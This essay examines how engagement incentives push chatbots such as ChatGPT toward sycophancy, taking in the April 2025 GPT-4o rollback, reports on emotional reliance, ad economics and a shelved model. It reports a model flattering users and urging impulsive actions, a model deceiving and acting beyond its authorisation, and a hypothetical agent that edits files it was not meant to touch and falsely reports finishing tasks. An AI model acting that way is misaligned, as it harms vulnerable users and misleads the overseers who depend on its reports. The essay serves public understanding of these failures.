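| Reply | Quality score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.6 |
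|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Training favours the candid reply at a weight of 0.3 but flattery at 0.6, although the quality scores haven't changed. AI researchers call this tendency to flatter sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its responses.

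Goodhart's law applies here too, but it can take effect faster than in a feed, where people have to notice that angry posts do well before writing more of them. In reinforcement learning, the software tries many responses and reinforces whichever kind scores well, without anyone needing to notice the pattern.

OpenAI also runs A/B tests on a small number of users before a launch, comparing ratings, choices between two responses, and usage. If training has already pushed the model towards pleasing people, these tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, because they measure whether people are pleased.

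### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Staff usually tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model.

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

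The café example shows how separate tests could miss this. The candid reply starts 0.2 ahead on quality, and adding ratings at a weight of 0.3 cuts its lead to 0.08. Suppose a second change also favours flattery by 0.12. Either change alone would leave the candid reply ahead by 0.08, but both together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model in what staff call "vibe checks", said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch review didn't include a test for it. Managers weighed the few testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

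OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

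In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second, on 2 May, it discussed the reward signals and the testers' doubts, and admitted that launching had been "the wrong call".

OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier and to announce even subtle updates. On paper, the blocking rule lets testers stop a product that does well on its metrics, which wellbeing staff at Meta often could not do, but OpenAI still decides when to apply the rule.

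### What employees told reporters

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The resulting account of the April launch is less flattering to OpenAI than the company's own.

Staff called the new version HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test had preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. A team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

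OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the Slack discussion wasn't part of the formal tests. But if the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its public account suggests.

A sycophancy test was also feasible. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own but hadn't finished it.

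The rollback did not remove all the flattery, either. OpenAI restored a version from March, known internally as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had included among the updates that made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A trained language model has no single setting for flattery, so removing flattery without losing other abilities takes more work than adjusting a feed, where a team can set the weight on angry reactions to zero and leave the other weights alone.

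Still, OpenAI corrected its worst mistake within days, whereas Facebook took years to fix how its ranking weighted the angry reaction, perhaps partly because flattery is easy to see. A user could post a screenshot of ChatGPT saying that a soggy cereal café "has potential", but Facebook users can't see which posts the ranking left out of their feeds.

### Return visits as a goal

OpenAI had not always paid much attention to usage. In early 2023 it hired a measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT and had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure.

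OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is close to Zuckerberg's argument that people do more of what they find valuable. The argument is more convincing for some uses of a chatbot than for a feed, since a programmer who keeps returning with code to fix has probably received code that works. But repeat visits are weak evidence of usefulness when someone returns every night to be told they are a genius.

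In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend.

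That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Better answers or a new feature could bring in 5% more users, so the goal doesn't prove that OpenAI made its model more flattering to attract people. But HH had already shown that a team can raise daily use by making a chatbot tell people what they want to hear.

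Around the same time, OpenAI began letting customers choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This relies on what customers say they want, which is often better than guessing from their clicks. But a person who is losing touch with reality may prefer the most agreeable option.

Some OpenAI employees had foreseen trouble years earlier. In 2020 they argued about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create artificial friends. Many users fell in love with these friends, and some said they relied on them to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought supplying the app was risky. Others thought adults should be free to use it. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

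### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT every day. A more humanlike voice made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

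Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use was the cause. It is still a reason not to treat a rise in use as good news for users.

After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations for signs of distress. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

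A small A/B test would have almost no chance of detecting harm this rare. Among 10,000 users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled the rate, there would be 14, while the other 9,986 might give the new model higher ratings. OpenAI also wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress when HH came out. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation.

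By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI by then faced five wrongful death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide that March and killed himself in April. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT "more supportive in moments of crisis".

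The cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. But they do suggest looking for severe harm to a few people, a different pattern from the small average changes in mood that researchers measured in the Facebook and Instagram trials. A chatbot could cause such harm even if it made most people's lives slightly easier.

### What an extra message is worth

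A feed company usually wants longer visits because each extra minute has room for more ads. Whether a chatbot company wants longer visits depends on who is paying. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent, the company has $15 left from a subscriber who gets 500 replies a month and $10 from one who gets 1,000.

Light users are worth more each month, but heavy users may stay longer. If 10% of the light users cancel each month, they stay for ten months on average and bring in $150 each. If only 5% of the heavy users cancel each month, they stay for 20 months and bring in $200. The company would then have a reason to encourage heavier use even though every reply costs it money. If 8% of heavy users cancelled, they would bring in only $125 each, and the company would do better with light users.

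Without ads, each reply to a free user costs the company one cent and earns nothing. If ads bring in two cents per reply, the company makes a one-cent profit on each, which gives it a direct reason to want more messages from users it previously subsidised.

Subscriptions and usage costs therefore weaken the incentive to maximize time, but they don't remove it. Many of OpenAI's business customers pay according to use, so OpenAI earns more when they use more. But they can see the bill and are likely to object if the software wastes their time.

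### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. On 31 August, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. Ads account for 2.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue of about $40 billion, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (정, 2026).

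If 1% more use raised ad revenue by 1%, OpenAI would gain $10 million a year and Meta would gain about $2.5 billion. OpenAI's incentive to increase use could grow quickly. By October ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). If ads earned $10 a year from each user, they would bring in $12 billion.

OpenAI has promised to keep ads from affecting ChatGPT's answers and says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the pledge in January, was sceptical, arguing that a company that makes money from ads finds it "hard not to optimize for more ads". A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described the promise about time as harder to keep than the others. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't committed to maintaining its advertising principles.

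Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, it can still aim for more daily users, as it did in late 2025. Someone who makes three short visits on different days adds more to that count than someone who makes one long visit. Meta's statement that it no longer sets goals for teenagers' time similarly doesn't rule out goals for how often they visit.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week the ad tests began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she had no moral objection to ads but expected OpenAI to face growing pressure to break its own rules, as Facebook had. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She worried that advertisers could use this "archive of human candor" to manipulate users.

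Hitzig also wrote that OpenAI was already optimizing for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. She was citing press reports, so her claim doesn't independently confirm what employees told the Times. Her more direct evidence about the company's priorities was her own experience, which had led her to think OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she joined to help answer.

She proposed charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent board binding authority over how companies use conversations for ads. Either would go further than a pledge, because the first would reduce the need for ads and the second would let outsiders overrule the company.

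SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Altman defends ads as a way to pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. That week, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign for its chatbot, Claude, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Hitzig noted that Claude had only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a very different way of making money, so Anthropic had less to gain from ads. Anthropic still has to compete for subscribers.

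The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks OpenAI's ads serve both to cover the cost of the 90% or more of users who don't pay and to let OpenAI give those users more expensive models, in the hope of deepening their engagement. More engagement could be good for users in this case, since Evans complains that many people use ChatGPT only once or twice a week and can't think what else to do with it.

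In March, about six weeks after it began testing ads, OpenAI reported that they had not affected its consumer trust metrics and that few people dismissed them. Google's long experiments found that people take much longer to learn to ignore poor ads than an ordinary test lasts, so the early result isn't very reassuring.

ChatGPT's ads also depend less on time spent than a feed's do. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user is trying to do over several messages, and an auction then helps decide which ad appears. Ten minutes of planning a kitchen renovation may be worth more to advertisers than two hours of talking about loneliness. That reduces the value of keeping a lonely person talking, but it creates a reason to steer conversations towards things people can buy, which a time limit wouldn't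 address.

### When engagement isn't the problem

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Jain also had concerns about how the model reported its work to the user. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the original request without checking back.

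The decision is consistent with the launch rules that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode, although the reported concerns were not about flattery, time spent or emotional reliance. Before adopting those rules, the company had mostly used its tests for deception to track progress, and the results didn't directly block launches. This time, poor results on such tests stopped a planned product during intense competition.

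Scrapping the Astra launch was probably easier to justify than holding back HH would have been. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Safety staff could point to that measured decline, whereas the testers who disliked HH had only their impressions, and the user data favoured HH. The Astra case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model that worried its testers also brought people back more often.

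Astra also shows a limit of the comparison with feeds. A feed can only show people posts, but a chatbot that works as an agent can use a computer on their behalf. It might spend an hour editing files while the user is at lunch, and the company couldn't use that hour to judge whether the user was hooked. The user might be delighted that the job took so little attention and not know that the agent had changed files it wasn't supposed to touch.

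User ratings could still encourage false reports. Suppose an agent completes eight of ten tasks but reports completing all ten. Users who don't check may rate it higher than an agent that admits to missing two, and a company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding the false report. In the reported remarks, Jain doesn't blame user feedback for Astra's behaviour. But to catch this kind of error, a team has to compare the agent's report with a record of what it did, because a satisfied user may not know that anything is wrong.
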